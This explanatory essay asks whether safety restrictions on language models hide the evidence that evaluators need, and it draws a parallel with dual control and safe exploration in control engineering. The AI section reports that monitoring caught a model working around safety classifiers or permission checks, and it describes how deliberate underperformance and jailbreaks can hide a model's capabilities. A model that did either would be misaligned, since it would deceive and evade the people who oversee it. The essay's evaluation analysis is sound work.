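# Do safety restrictions starve evaluators of the evidence needed to verify a system?

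## What must an evaluator observe, and what can a restriction hide?

Safety evaluation tests whether and how an AI system could cause serious harm. Companies that build large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, run these tests before they release a model. Government institutes and independent firms run additional tests. The tests typically cover cyberattacks, chemical and biological weapons, and actions that a model takes without its operators' approval. The results help determine whether a model is released, to whom, and with what protections.

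Most models already have some safeguards when an outside evaluator first gets access to them. A safeguard is any measure that limits harmful behaviour, such as training a model to refuse dangerous requests, a filter that blocks those requests, or a ban on internet access. A safeguard that keeps a user from getting a recipe for nerve gas also keeps an evaluator from finding out whether the model could produce one without it. Control engineers have studied a version of this conflict since 1960, under the name dual control.

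Distinguishing capability from propensity clears up much of the confusion around the problem. Capability is what a system can do given some input, set of tools or modification, whether or not it normally does it. Propensity is what it tends to do in a given setting. A locksmith has the capability to open the neighbours' front door but usually little propensity to do so. *PropensityBench* (2025) plots models' propensity for unsafe choices against their rank on a public leaderboard of general ability and finds the two largely unrelated, so a measurement of one is a poor guide to the other.

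A test does not directly record a system's capabilities or its propensities. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025) separates competence, the possession of a capability, from performance, its successful display, and evaluators see only performance. Performance also depends on propensities. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (2026) reports that systems with similar capabilities differ predictably in performance when they differ in traits such as risk aversion. An evaluator therefore has to assume that a system was trying in order to conclude from a bad score that it lacks the capability.

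### Cannot, will not, is prevented

A company or regulator can ask an evaluator to verify three quite different claims: that a system cannot do some harmful thing, that it will not do it, or that it is prevented from doing it. Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Cases*, call these inability, trustworthiness and control. They treat them as building blocks of a safety case, a structured argument that a system is unlikely to cause a catastrophe. (They add a fourth, deference to trusted AI advisors, for much more powerful systems.)

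"Cannot" has the widest scope of the three because it covers every realistic setting, including one where the system runs on unmonitored servers with plenty of computing power. To gather the evidence, a red team, people who play the attacker, first lists the ways in which the system or its users could cause the harm. To avoid testing directly whether a model can build a bioweapon, the team designs safe proxy tasks, chosen so that a system that fails them could not cause the real harm. The system must then fail these tasks despite a serious attempt to make it succeed.

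That attempt is called elicitation, and it aims to bring out the best performance a model is capable of. It can involve only better prompts, or it can involve fine-tuning (further training of a finished model on a smaller set of examples or rewards) or a better scaffold (software that gives the model tools, memory and repeated attempts). Clymer and colleagues regard fine-tuning on human demonstrations as the gold standard, but concede that nobody understands its assumptions well. They also expect someone to build a better scaffold after the test, so they want a margin of safety in which the model also fails at much easier versions of the task.

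One success proves that a system has a capability, but a failure has many possible explanations. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) states that current tests cannot yet rule out a given harmful capability.

Showing that a model "will not" cause harm takes different evidence from showing that it "cannot". The evaluator has to watch the model behave safely in many situations where it could do harm. Refusals in these situations give some support to "will not", though even a thousand of them wouldn't show that the model is incapable of harm. But a deployed model receives far more inputs than any test contains, and a rare one may trigger harmful behavior. Users may also collectively try harder than the evaluators did to find jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model past its own refusals.

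To test a claim that something "is prevented", the evaluator assumes the worst of the system and its users, lets them pursue their best strategy, and checks whether the safeguards hold. The safeguards must be switched on for this test. The developer must also protect the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) from theft, because a thief could run the model without any safeguards.

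A single document can rest on all three claims. In its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic judges that the model cannot replace the rare experts needed for a novel biological weapon. For known weapons, it treats the model as capable of giving significant help and relies on classifiers, access controls and protection of the weights. On the model's own conduct, it offers "will not" evidence, including monitoring in which the model worked around safety classifiers or permission checks in fewer than 0.01% of completions. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) predicted roughly this shift. It expected early safety cases to rely on inability and other arguments to become necessary as models crossed dangerous thresholds.

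### What each restriction conceals

Refusal training teaches a model to decline harmful requests. Because the restriction is in the weights, an evaluator with ordinary access cannot turn it off, and a test of dangerous knowledge partly measures the model's willingness to answer. The usual solution is a helpful-only model, a version trained to comply with all requests and made for testing, not release. Anthropic drew several of its scores on known biological weapons from an earlier helpful-only version of Mythos 5.1 because those tests were prone to what it calls "refusal-based underperformance". Even that version occasionally refused or underperformed on a small fraction of the biology tasks.

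Filters are separate programs, usually classifiers, that screen a model's inputs or outputs. When an input filter fires, the model never receives the prompt, so the evaluator learns about the filter but not about the model's capability or propensity. Anthropic, for example, offers its current flagship in two forms. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), Fable and Mythos are the same underlying model, and Fable carries the strong cybersecurity and biology safeguards that make general release possible.

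A filter can also replace a model's answer instead of blocking it. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) explains that Fable 5 passed queries on some topics to a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, in the newsletter The Batch, reports that Anthropic's coding tool noted the switch in a separate log event and not in the answer, so outside testers had to search the logs to learn which model they had graded. Substitution can also make a model's propensities harder to measure. *The Cage Is in the Table Now* (2026), by the blogger paddo, quotes Anthropic's finding that Fable 5.1 with its fallbacks measured slightly less aligned than Mythos 5.1 alone, because the fallback models answered some requests that Mythos would have refused.

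Limits on tools and internet access hide abilities that a model can only demonstrate by acting. A model that can only write text may describe a network intrusion convincingly, but the evaluator still doesn't know whether it could carry one out. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) point out in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* that scaffolding can change performance considerably while the underlying model stays the same. A failure in a locked-down environment is therefore decent evidence of what the model can do there, but much weaker evidence of what it could do with a terminal, a browser and a week to work.

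The remaining restrictions apply to the evaluator. Charnock and colleagues distinguish three levels of access: black-box (send prompts and read outputs), grey-box (also see some of the internals and fine-tune the model), and white-box (see everything). Limited access mostly hides the cause of a failure. An evaluator who can read the system prompt, the developer's standing instructions to the model, may discover that the model failed to answer because of an instruction rather than a lack of knowledge. One who can read the model's written reasoning can sometimes find the decision to refuse there. Evaluators can also be short of time. The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI suggests at least 20 business days for most evaluations, but outside evaluators of Claude Sonnet 4.5 had about a week, which leaves little time to build a scaffold or rerun a failed test.

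### Two models with the same score

Engineers and statisticians call a property identifiable when the data that a test produces are enough to determine its value. Suppose an evaluator puts 1,000 dangerous questions to two models. Model A can answer 80% of them correctly but refuses 90% at random. Model B can answer only 8% and refuses nothing. On average, the results look like this:

| | Refused | Answered | Correct | Score if refusals count as failures | Score on answered questions |
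|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 900 | 100 | 80 | 8% | 80% |
| Model B | 0 | 1,000 | 80 | 8% | 8% |

If c is a model's capability (the share of questions it would get right if it answered all of them) and r is its refusal rate, its headline score is s = c × (1 − r). This is one equation with two unknowns, so a score of 0.08 fits many combinations of c and r equally well. More questions of the same kind would measure s more precisely but still wouldn't determine c. Model A is the greater concern because a jailbreak or a stolen copy could release ten times the knowledge that Model B has.

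Real models show milder versions of this. Anthropic found that Opus 4.8 was somewhat more capable than its predecessor, Opus 4.7, on most of the company's cybersecurity tests without safeguards, but that the two were comparable with safeguards on. The scoring rule can matter even more. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that Fable 5 scored 93.18% on one set of graduate-level science questions when Opus 4.8 filled in for refusals, and 55.56% when refusals counted as failures.

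The obvious fix is to record refusals separately. The evaluator then knows r as well as s, and can calculate c = s / (1 − r), which gives 0.08 / 0.1 = 80% for Model A. This works if the refusals are random, and the only loss is precision. The standard error is about 4 percentage points with 100 answers, compared with about 1.3 with 1,000, and the evaluator can make up the difference by asking ten times as many questions.

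But refusals aren't random, because refusal training teaches a model to refuse particular kinds of questions. Suppose 100 of the 1,000 questions in the example sound innocent and 900 sound dangerous, and the model answers only the innocent ones. The record is identical to Model A's, and the division still gives 80%, but that figure now describes only the innocent questions. The model might be able to answer none of the other 900 correctly, which would put its capability at 8%, or all of them, which would put it at 98%. Without some assumption about why the model refused, the data are consistent with any value in that range.

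The bioinformatics company LatchBio found that Fable 5.1 did not refuse genomic tasks that involved no interpretation, such as counting the differences between a sequence and a reference. A score based only on the tasks it did not refuse is therefore biased towards more mechanical work. On one LatchBio benchmark, the model's refusal rate also depended on the scaffold, at 49.3% with one and 16.8% with another.

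The most careful study of the scoring step comes from a neighbouring field, the auditing of models for social bias. In *Refusal Is Not Scored*, Kashif, Sadek and colleagues (2026) gave three small models prompts about Americans and North Koreans. In one dataset, Llama 3.1 refused 43 of 60 prompts about North Koreans and 20 of 60 about Americans. Auditors commonly discard refusals before scoring, which removes this disparity from the results. Including the refusals did not solve the problem, because one word-list instrument rated a polite refusal as free of bias, making the group that met more refusals appear less badly treated. Kashif, Sadek and colleagues recommend reporting each group's refusal rate next to its score on completed answers. For dangerous capabilities, the equivalent would be a refusal rate for each type of question, which would at least show where evidence is missing.

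All of this assumes that an evaluator can recognise a refusal. Kashif and colleagues nearly missed 20 refusals because the model had typed "can't" with a curly apostrophe and their search looked for a straight one. Missing them would have cut the measured disparity on their second dataset from 1.76 to 1.15. *The Missing "I Don't Know"* (2026) warns against counting safety refusals in capability scores together with replies in which a model declines for lack of knowledge, but the two are hard to separate. In *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (2026), one coding rule counted 20% of a model's replies as abstentions, and another counted 1% of the same replies.

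Some restrictions produce worse answers instead of visible refusals. The Batch's *Behold Mythos!* reports that Fable 5, at its launch, gave degraded responses to prompts about building cutting-edge AI. Suppose Model A did the same, giving vague or wrong answers to the 900 dangerous questions it now declines. Its record would show 1,000 answers, 80 correct and no refusals. Model B has the same record, so counting refusals separately would no longer distinguish the two models. A model that underperforms on purpose would also produce this record.

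### What is in dispute

Restrictions can starve evaluators of evidence when the claim is that a system cannot do something and the evaluator has only the restricted version. But sometimes a restricted system provides enough evidence. In *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations*, Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues (2025) tested four released models on about 400 multiple-choice chemistry questions, worded mildly enough that the models almost never refused. This gave a lower bound on the models' dangerous knowledge without removing any safeguard. When they turned the questions into open requests and kept the 39 that a safety classifier flagged as unsafe, three of the four models complied with only 10–15%.

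Bowen and colleagues want to measure both what the unrestricted model can do and how reliably the released model refuses. A dangerous model that refuses well may be safe enough to offer through a company's own servers but too dangerous to release as downloadable weights, and neither test alone would reveal this. They therefore reject the view that it is enough to show either that the unrestricted model lacks a dangerous capability or that the released model reliably refuses to use it.

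Sometimes the evaluator needs to test the restriction itself. The public uses the model with its filters on, so an evaluator who removes them to verify "is prevented" tests a system the public can't reach. But restrictions can still hide some of the evidence for this claim, since Clymer and colleagues support it with the same tests as inability, aimed at the capability to evade safeguards. If a filter has stopped every attack by a model of unknown strength, the filter may be strong or the attacks may have been weak.

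## Why does tight control make a system harder to learn about?

Control engineers build devices that hold a system to some desired behaviour, such as an autopilot that keeps an aircraft on its heading. Most of these controllers use feedback, which means they measure the system's output, compare it with a target and change the input to shrink the difference. To design one well, an engineer has to know how the system responds to its inputs. Past data can show this only if the inputs varied enough, and a simple feedback controller makes every input a predictable reaction to the last output. Even a large amount of data from such a system can contain almost nothing about how it would respond to any other input.

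In *Dual control theory. I* (1960), the Soviet engineer Aleksandr Feldbaum made this conflict a subject of its own by introducing dual control, in which each action both steers a system and yields information about it. A small example shows why one action has to do both.

### One record, two reactors

Suppose a controller regulates the temperature of a chemical reactor once a minute. Let y(t) be the reactor's deviation from its target temperature at minute t, and u(t) the heating (if positive) or cooling (if negative) that the controller applies. The reactor obeys

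y(t+1) = a·y(t) + b·u(t) + noise

Here a is the share of a deviation that remains a minute later if the controller does nothing, and b, the gain, is how strongly the input affects the temperature. The noise has standard deviation σ. The controller follows the rule u = −0.5y, so it applies half a unit of cooling for every degree of excess heat.

Putting the rule into the equation gives y(t+1) = (a − 0.5b)·y(t) + noise. The data depend on a and b only through a − 0.5b. This value is 0.4 for a reactor with a = 0.6 and b = 0.4, and also for one with a = 1.2 and b = 1.6. With 10,000 minutes of data and σ = 1, an engineer could estimate the 0.4 with a standard error of about 0.01 but still couldn't tell which of the two reactors produced the data.

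The difference appears when someone switches the controller off. Without noise, a deviation of 1 degree in the first reactor fades to 0.006 degrees in ten minutes. In the second it grows to 6 degrees in ten minutes and 38 in twenty, because the heat from the reaction speeds the reaction up. Trying to improve the controller could also be dangerous. The best rule for the first reactor is u = −1.5y, which cancels each deviation (0.6 − 0.4 × 1.5 = 0). In the second reactor the same rule gives 1.2 − 1.6 × 1.5 = −1.2, so every deviation changes sign and grows by 20% each minute.

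Infinitely many other reactors would behave the same way as these two under this controller. *Adaptive Control* (Åström, 2020) shows that under the feedback u = −ky, adding any number d to b and k·d to a leaves the relation between input and output unchanged. Here k is 0.5, and the two reactors differ by d = 1.2. An engineer who plotted temperature against input would get a perfect straight line with a slope of −2, but that line describes the controller, since u = −0.5y is equivalent to y = −2u. Åström also gives the general result that when only disturbances drive the loop, an attempt to identify the system returns the negative inverse of the controller.

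One solution is to change the controller temporarily. Under the gentler rule u = −0.25y, the first reactor keeps 0.5 of each deviation and the second keeps 0.8, so their records differ. This also loosens regulation. With σ = 1, the mean squared deviation rises from 1.19 in both reactors to 1.33 in the first and 2.78 in the second.

### What a test signal reveals, and what it costs

Engineers have a precise condition, called persistent excitation, for data that vary enough to learn from. Let φ(t) be the column of quantities that multiply the unknown parameters, here y(t) and u(t), and let φᵀ be the same quantities as a row. The product φφᵀ is then a 2×2 matrix with y² and u² on the diagonal and y·u in the other two entries. The data are persistently exciting if, for some fixed window length and some number α above zero, the sum of φφᵀ over every window of that length is at least αI, where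 I is the identity matrix. This means that for any weighted combination of y and u whose squared weights add up to 1, the squared values of that combination must add up to at least α over each window. Annaswamy and Fradkov (2021) explain in *A Historical Perspective of Adaptive Control and Learning* that conditions of this kind determine whether parameter estimates converge to the true values.

Feedback alone fails the test. If u is always −0.5y, the sum of φφᵀ equals the sum of y² multiplied by the matrix

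| | y | u |
|---|---|---|
| **y** | 1 | −0.5 |
| **u** | −0.5 | 0.25 |

The second row is −0.5 times the first, so the matrix has rank one and contains information in only one direction. The combination y + 2u is zero at every moment, so its sum is also zero and never reaches α. The data therefore give no information in the direction of one part a to two parts b, which is the direction from the first reactor (0.6, 0.4) to the second (1.2, 1.6). More data increase the sum of y², but the information in this direction stays at zero.

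Estimating more unknowns in a system requires a more varied input. In Åström's classification, a constant input is persistently exciting of order 1 and a sine wave of order 2, which roughly means that they can be used to estimate one and two coefficients, respectively, of the system's response to its inputs. White noise can be used to estimate any number of coefficients.

The standard remedy is to add a known random test signal w to the input, so that u = −0.5y + w. A common choice, which Ritschel (2025), in *Stochastic Adaptive Control*, includes among possible probing signals, is a pseudo-random binary sequence that jumps between two values, say +s and −s. The reactor's equation becomes

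y(t+1) = (a − 0.5b)·y(t) + b·w(t) + noise

The engineer knows w, and w is unrelated to the noise or the current temperature. Any part of the next temperature that varies with w must therefore be due to b. Once the engineer knows b, they can calculate a from the combined value of 0.4.

After N steps, the standard error of the estimate of b is about σ/(s√N), where s is the test signal's standard deviation. With σ = 1 and s = 0.1, the standard error is 1 after 100 steps and 0.1 after 10,000. The two reactors differ by 1.2 in b, which is barely more than one standard error after 100 minutes of testing but 12 standard errors after 10,000 minutes (about a week).

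The test signal also disturbs the reactor. It raises the mean squared deviation from σ²/(1 − 0.4²) to (σ² + b²s²)/(1 − 0.4²). With s = 0.1, that is an increase of 0.16% in the first reactor and 2.6% in the second. An engineer could reach the same accuracy in 100 minutes with s = 1, but the mean squared deviation would then rise by 16% in the first reactor and 256% in the second. Summed over the whole test, the extra squared deviation is the same for either value of s, about 19 squared degrees in the first reactor and 305 in the second, because both it and the accuracy depend on N × s².

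Once the engineer knows a and b, they can cancel each deviation and bring the mean squared deviation down from 1.19 to about 1. At that rate, the improvement takes about 100 minutes in the first reactor and 1,600 in the second to offset the total deviation added by the test. The difficulty is that this total depends on b, which the test is supposed to measure. If a reactor can't tolerate large deviations, the engineer needs either a weak signal and a long wait, or one of the methods that probe within safety limits.

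Willems and colleagues connected persistency of excitation to prediction in *A note on persistency of excitation* (2005). Rantzer's *Dual Control Revisited* cites it for the "fundamental lemma" that engineers now use to design controllers directly from data. The lemma applies to noise-free linear systems whose inputs can steer them to any state. If the input in one recorded run was exciting enough, every possible behaviour of the system over a given length of time is a sum of scaled stretches of that run, so there is no need to estimate a and b explicitly. The record of the reactor under pure feedback lacks this excitation. Every stretch of it satisfies u = −0.5y, so every sum of scaled stretches does too, and none of these sums can describe a hot reactor with the controller off.

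### Steering and investigating at once

A fixed test signal disturbs the system equally whether the engineer knows b well or hardly at all. Feldbaum instead looked for the best sequence of actions overall, counting both what each action does to the system now and what it reveals for later. *Dual control theory. II* (1960) derived the general form of the optimal procedure for open-loop systems, which run without feedback, and for closed-loop ones. *Theory of dual control* (1961) applied it to stabilising a linear system and to automatically searching for the lowest point of a parabola. *Dual control theory. IV* (1961) extended the procedure to systems with memory. In *On a class of dual control learning systems* (1964), Feldbaum described dual control as combining "trial actions of a cognitive nature" with directive ones that bring the system to the required state.

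Uncertainty can change the best action in two opposite ways. Caution means acting less forcefully because the action's effect is uncertain. Probing means acting to learn about the system, at the expense of some present performance. Rantzer's example of probing is an antenna that must point at a target but measures only signal strength. The signal strength shows how far off the antenna is, but not on which side. The controller has to move the antenna and see whether the signal improves, and half the time the first move will be in the wrong direction.

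To find the best balance, Feldbaum used dynamic programming, a method that the American mathematician Richard Bellman had published in 1957. It solves a problem with many steps by working backwards from the last one. At the last step there is no future to learn for, so the best action is the one with the lowest expected loss. At each earlier step, the best action minimises the expected loss from that step plus the expected loss from acting optimally afterwards.

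For dual control, the trick is to treat the controller's knowledge as part of the state of the system. Åström and Helmersson (1986), in *Dual Control of an Integrator with Unknown Gain*, solved one of the simplest cases, y(t+1) = y(t) + b·u(t) + noise, where only b is unknown. Three numbers describe the situation at any moment: the output y, the current estimate of the gain, b̂, and the variance of that estimate, P. If V(y, b̂, P) is the lowest expected cost from then on, the Bellman equation is

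V(y, b̂, P) = minimum over u of the expected value of [next y² + next V]

The first term in the brackets rewards steering. The second accounts for learning, because the next value of P, σ²P/(σ² + u²P), depends on the input u. With σ = 1 and P = 1, an input of 0 leaves P at 1, an input of 1 halves it, and an input of 3 cuts it to 0.1. If lower uncertainty will improve later steering enough, the minimum moves to a larger input than the current step alone would justify, so the equation produces probing without an explicit term for it.

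The equation is easy to write down but usually too hard to solve. Tse (1974), in *Adaptive Dual Control Methods*, explains that V generally has no formula. A computer has to store it as a table covering every combination of state and knowledge, and a full description of that knowledge may keep growing as data arrive. For the system with one unknown, Åström could rescale the three numbers into two, and a grid with 128 points on each axis has 16,384 cells. The reactor with both a and b unknown needs six numbers (the temperature, two estimates, two variances and a covariance), so a grid at the same resolution has over 4 trillion cells. Tse's test case had three state variables and six unknown parameters, so even a simplified description with only averages and covariances takes 54 numbers.

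An exception is a linear system with known parameters, normally distributed noise and a quadratic cost. In such a system, the inputs don't affect how accurately the controller can estimate the state. Probing therefore doesn't help, and the exact solution is to act as if the current estimate of the state were correct, a rule known as certainty equivalence. This result fails when the parameters are unknown, because larger inputs improve the estimates.

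### How caution turns a controller off

Since the full solution is out of reach, engineers look for shortcuts, and a natural one is to optimise a single step at a time while taking uncertainty into account. Consider an even simpler system, y(t+1) = b·u(t) + noise, whose output should be r. The expected squared miss is

(r − b̂u)² + P·u² + σ²

The first part is the miss that the controller expects if its estimate is right. The second is the extra error from not knowing b, and it grows with the square of the input, so large inputs through a poorly known gain are risky. Setting the derivative with respect to u to zero gives the cautious controller:

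u = r·b̂/(b̂² + P)

With r = 1 and b̂ = 0.5, a certainty-equivalence controller would apply u = 2 however shaky its estimate. The cautious controller applies much less as the uncertainty rises. The last column gives the uncertainty that remains after one more observation, with σ = 1:

| Uncertainty P | Input u | P after the next observation |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 1 | 0.20 |
| 1 | 0.4 | 0.86 |
| 4 | 0.12 | 3.79 |

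When the gain is very uncertain, the controller uses small inputs, which reveal little about the gain, so most of the uncertainty remains. One observation removes 20% of the uncertainty at P = 0.25 but only 5% at P = 4. Control is also poor at P = 4, where an input of 0.12 produces an expected output of 0.06 against a target of 1. Engineers call this the turn-off phenomenon, and *On the Turn Off Phenomenon in Adaptive Control* (Wittenmark, 1971) is devoted to it.

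If b never changes, every nonzero input still provides a little information about it, and the controller may eventually recover. Drift in b is more dangerous. With r = σ = 1, the formulas imply that one observation can never reduce P by more than b̂². Suppose drift adds 0.04 to P at every step. While b̂ is 0.5, each observation can reduce P by up to 0.25, so P settles near 0.2 and the inputs stay around 1.1. But if b̂ falls to 0.1, each observation can reduce P by at most 0.01, so P grows by at least 0.03 per step. After a hundred steps, P is above 3 and the input is about 0.03. This calculation holds b̂ at 0.1, but in practice noise keeps moving the estimate and may push it high enough for the inputs to grow again. Ritschel accordingly recommends cautious control for systems with constant or nearly constant parameters and advises against it for systems that vary over time.

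Many practical dual controllers keep the cautious rule and add some probing to it, as Wittenmark (2002), in *Adaptive dual control*, notes. The crudest fix is a floor under the size of the input. Ritschel points out that this doesn't prevent turn-off, though it does add a disturbance when turn-off happens. Another is to put a bonus for reducing uncertainty into the cost function. In one version from Ritschel's lecture, a single weight ρ covers the whole range of behaviour, and for the simple system above it gives

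u = r·b̂/(b̂² − ρP)

With b̂ = 0.5 and P = 0.25, ρ = −1 gives the cautious input of 1, ρ = 0 gives the certainty-equivalence input of 2, and ρ = 0.5 gives a probing input of 4. At ρ = 1 the denominator is zero and the input becomes infinite, so the bonus needs careful tuning.

### When is probing worth the cost?

Bar-Shalom and Tse (1976), in *Caution, Probing, and the Value of Information*, found a way to quantify the value of information before it is collected. Without knowing what it will observe, a controller can calculate how much a future observation will reduce its uncertainty and how much that will lower the expected cost. Their approximation splits the expected cost of an action into three terms. The first is the cost if there were no uncertainty. The second, caution, covers uncertainty that the action can't reduce but whose effect on the cost it can raise or lower. The third, probing,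 covers the uncertainty that will remain when the controller makes its later decisions, which the action can reduce.

They tried this on a two-step system with an unknown gain and a constant push away from the target. In the first case, the gain had an expected value of −0.5 and a variance of 0.5. Ignoring uncertainty gave a first input of 2.53. Adding the caution and probing terms lowered it to 1.33, because caution outweighed probing. They simulated each candidate input 10,000 times and found that the optimum was 1.63.

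In their fourth case the expected gain was zero. The actual gain was almost certainly not zero, but it was as likely to be positive as negative, so applying an input would not help on average. Certainty equivalence and three more elaborate methods all applied no input, at an average cost of 24.10. Applying no input produced no information about the gain, so the reason for applying none still held at the second step. The controller with a probing term applied an input of 2.40, although the direction of its effect was unknown, and used the observed result at the second step. Its average cost was 18.70, close to the optimum of 17.60.

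Bar-Shalom and Tse conclude that caution dominated in the other six cases. Their simulations support this for five of them, in which the optimal first input was well below the certainty-equivalence one. In the remaining case, the optimal input was more than twice as large as the certainty-equivalence one (0.85 against 0.34), because deviations after the first step were not penalized and probing therefore carried little penalty. Their probing controller chose 0.08, so an approximate value of information can evidently move the input in the wrong direction. The controller's cost was slightly higher than that of certainty equivalence (0.681 against 0.656).

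Bar-Shalom (1981), in *Stochastic dynamic programming*, later classified control problems by which effect dominates, to show where a sophisticated method is worth the trouble. Stability matters a great deal. For a system with a known *a* and a gain that can take only two values, the optimal policy does no probing when *a* is small and probes in a wider range of situations as the system becomes more unstable.

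Longer tasks give a controller more time to use what it learns. Tse simulated a system with six unknown parameters that had to reach a target value at the end of a run. Over 20 runs, the average loss was 6 for a controller given the parameters, 14 for an approximate dual controller, and 114 for certainty equivalence. The dual controller had a lower loss than certainty equivalence although it used more than twice as much control energy before the final step. In its worst run, the dual controller had a loss of 53, compared with 458 for certainty equivalence.

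Tse then made the task harder by requiring all three state variables to reach set values. The loss rose to 15 for the informed controller and 28 for the dual controller, but fell from 114 to 104 for the certainty-equivalence controller. The harder task had forced the certainty-equivalence controller to use larger inputs earlier, which happened to reveal the parameters. Tse calls this accidental learning. In the easier task, the controller could use little input until almost the end, and by then its parameter estimates were too poor for it to hit the target.

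But a dual controller gathers information only as far as it improves control, which can be much less than an engineer would want. Cai and Ydstie, in *Dual Adaptive Model Predictive Control with Disturbances*, simulated the same kind of system as the reactor, with true values of a = 1 and b = 2 and initial estimates of 3 and 6. The certainty-equivalence controller drove its inputs to their limits, and the resulting spike in the output supplied enough information to bring its estimates close to the true values. The dual controller avoided the spike and performed about as well as a controller given the true values, but its estimates never converged. When Cai and Ydstie gave the noise a slight bias, the certainty-equivalence controller lost control of the system, while the dual controller again kept it steady. By then the dual controller's estimate of b was 0.015, less than a hundredth of the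 true value. Its estimate of a was 1.7, which implies a system that would run away within minutes of losing its controller, whereas the real one would only drift.

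## Can a system be probed enough without leaving safe limits?

A test signal makes a reactor's temperature vary more on average, but the engineer may worry more about the worst moment, since a single overheating can ruin the plant. Control researchers who work on safe exploration therefore set hard limits on a system's state and inputs, and look for ways to learn about the system without crossing them, or with only a small, known chance of doing so.

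### Adding noise to a safe controller

Dean, Tu and colleagues (2019), in *Safely Learning to Control the Constrained Linear Quadratic Regulator*, design a controller that leaves some room inside the limits and use that room for a test signal. Their systems have the same form as the reactor, x(t+1) = Ax(t) + Bu(t) + noise, except that the state x and the input u can each consist of several numbers, so A and B are matrices. The method has five steps:

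1. The engineer begins with rough estimates of A and B and a bound on how far off they are. Without such knowledge, Dean and colleagues point out, no guarantee of safety is possible.
2. The engineer picks a random test signal that never exceeds some size s, and counts its effect on the state as extra noise.
3. A computer looks for a controller that respects the limits under the worst possible noise and for every A and B within the error bound. If it finds one, the engineer has a proof of safety. Otherwise the engineer has to try a smaller s or get better estimates.
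4. The engineer runs the system with the test signal added to the controller's output, and fits A and B to the data.
5. With the improved estimates, the engineer designs a better controller and drops the test signal.

After N steps, the error in the estimates is, with high probability, at most about

C × (σ/s) × √((n + m)/N)

where σ is the size of the noise, n and m are the numbers of state and input variables, and C is larger for controllers that react strongly to disturbances. (The full bound also has a logarithmic factor.) An engineer who has to halve the test signal therefore needs about four times as much data. C depends on the true system, so nobody can calculate this bound in advance, but the safety guarantee doesn't rely on it.

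The reactor shows how much a limit can slow learning. Suppose noise moves the temperature up or down by 1 degree each minute. The engineer keeps the rule u = −0.5y and adds a signal that jumps between +s and −s. Routine data have shown that 0.4 of each deviation remains a minute later, so the deviation stays within (1 + bs)/(1 − 0.4) degrees. The engineer doesn't know the gain b, so has to choose an s that is safe for the largest value b might have.

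| Limit on deviation | Largest safe s if b may be 1.6 | Minutes to estimate b with a standard error of 0.1 | Largest safe s if b is at most 0.4 | Minutes to the same accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 degrees | 0.5 | 400 | 2 | 25 |
| 2 degrees | 0.125 | 6,400 | 0.5 | 400 |
| 1.8 degrees | 0.05 | 40,000 | 0.2 | 2,500 |

Tightening the limit from 3 degrees to 2 makes the test 16 times longer. With a limit of 1.67 degrees, noise alone can reach it, which leaves no room for a test signal. But early data can make the rest of the test faster. If they rule out a gain above 0.4, the engineer can safely use a signal four times as strong, which cuts the remaining time by a factor of 16.

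Dean and colleagues found the same pattern in simulations of a system with two state variables. The largest test signal for which the computer could find a safe controller shrank as the limits tightened and grew as the estimates improved. Better estimates also made the controller abruptly less cautious. No controller met the stricter limits required by the paper's performance guarantee when the estimates had errors of 0.05 or more, but at 0.03 or less, meeting those limits barely reduced performance.

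A simpler design leaves the existing controller in place and checks its decisions. *Learning Safety Filters for Unknown Discrete-Time Linear Systems* (Farokhi, Leong and colleagues, 2021) describes a program that changes each proposed input as little as possible to keep the next state within the limits with high probability. It keeps the predicted state some distance inside the limits to allow for noise and model errors. The allowance for model errors starts wide and shrinks to zero as data accumulate, provided that the inputs are persistently exciting, meaning varied enough to identify the system's dynamics. The filter does not add this variation, so if the original controller is a simple feedback rule, the allowance may stay wide indefinitely.

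### Growing a safe region from one safe action

Sometimes an engineer has no usable estimates but knows one safe action. In a data centre, running the fans and the cooling water at full power is expensive but keeps the air cool enough. Lu, Zinkevich and colleagues (2017), in *Safe Exploration for Identifying Linear Systems via Robust Optimization*, start from such an action. From the data so far, they calculate a set of models that very probably contains the true one. They draw a ball around the safe action, in the space of possible fan speeds and water flows, and search by computer for a model in the set and a sequence of actions in the ball that would together break a limit. If the search fails, they double the radius and try again. Once a search succeeds, they narrow down the largest radius that passes. The engineer can then take any actions inside that ball, and the new data shrink the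 set of models and allow a larger ball.

The computer has to check whole sequences because a safe step can lead to a state with no safe way out. Lu and colleagues give an example that can be pictured as a room with a heating pipe. Each minute, the room's temperature becomes half its old value plus the heat in the pipe, and the input sets the heat in the pipe for the next minute. The temperature limit is 1, and the room starts at 0.5 with a cold pipe. An input of 1 leaves the room at a safe 0.25 after one minute, but the pipe now holds 1 unit of heat. The room will therefore reach 1.125 in the following minute, whatever the next input is.

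They tried the method on a simulated cooling unit based on one of Google's, with five state variables and two inputs. When the error in the model exceeded about 2%, the computed safe region shrank to the starting action alone, and repeating one action reveals little about the others. The algorithm gets around this by assuming that a small ball around the starting action is already safe. After 20,000 steps, equivalent to about a week on a single unit, the model's actual error was 0.0045 with exploration from up to 14 balls and 0.0075 with exploration from one. The guaranteed error, which sets the size of the balls, was four to five times as large in both cases, so the method still ruled out some safe actions. However, these experiments only required the expected temperature to stay within the limit, and the computer's search for violations is approximate and can miss one.

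The cooling unit is linear, so the same few coefficients govern every action, and tests near the starting point give information about distant actions. Without such a formula, the engineer needs another reason to believe that an untested setting is safe. A common one is smoothness. Suppose a machine must not exceed 10 degrees, and the engineer knows that turning its dial by one unit changes the temperature by at most 2 degrees. At setting 0 the machine is at 4 degrees, so every setting up to 3 must be safe. A test at 3 gives 8 degrees, which extends the safe range to 4. A test at 4 gives 9.6 degrees, which extends it only to 4.2. The SafeOpt algorithm (Yanan Sui and colleagues, 2015) combines this kind of reasoning with a statistical model of the unknown function.

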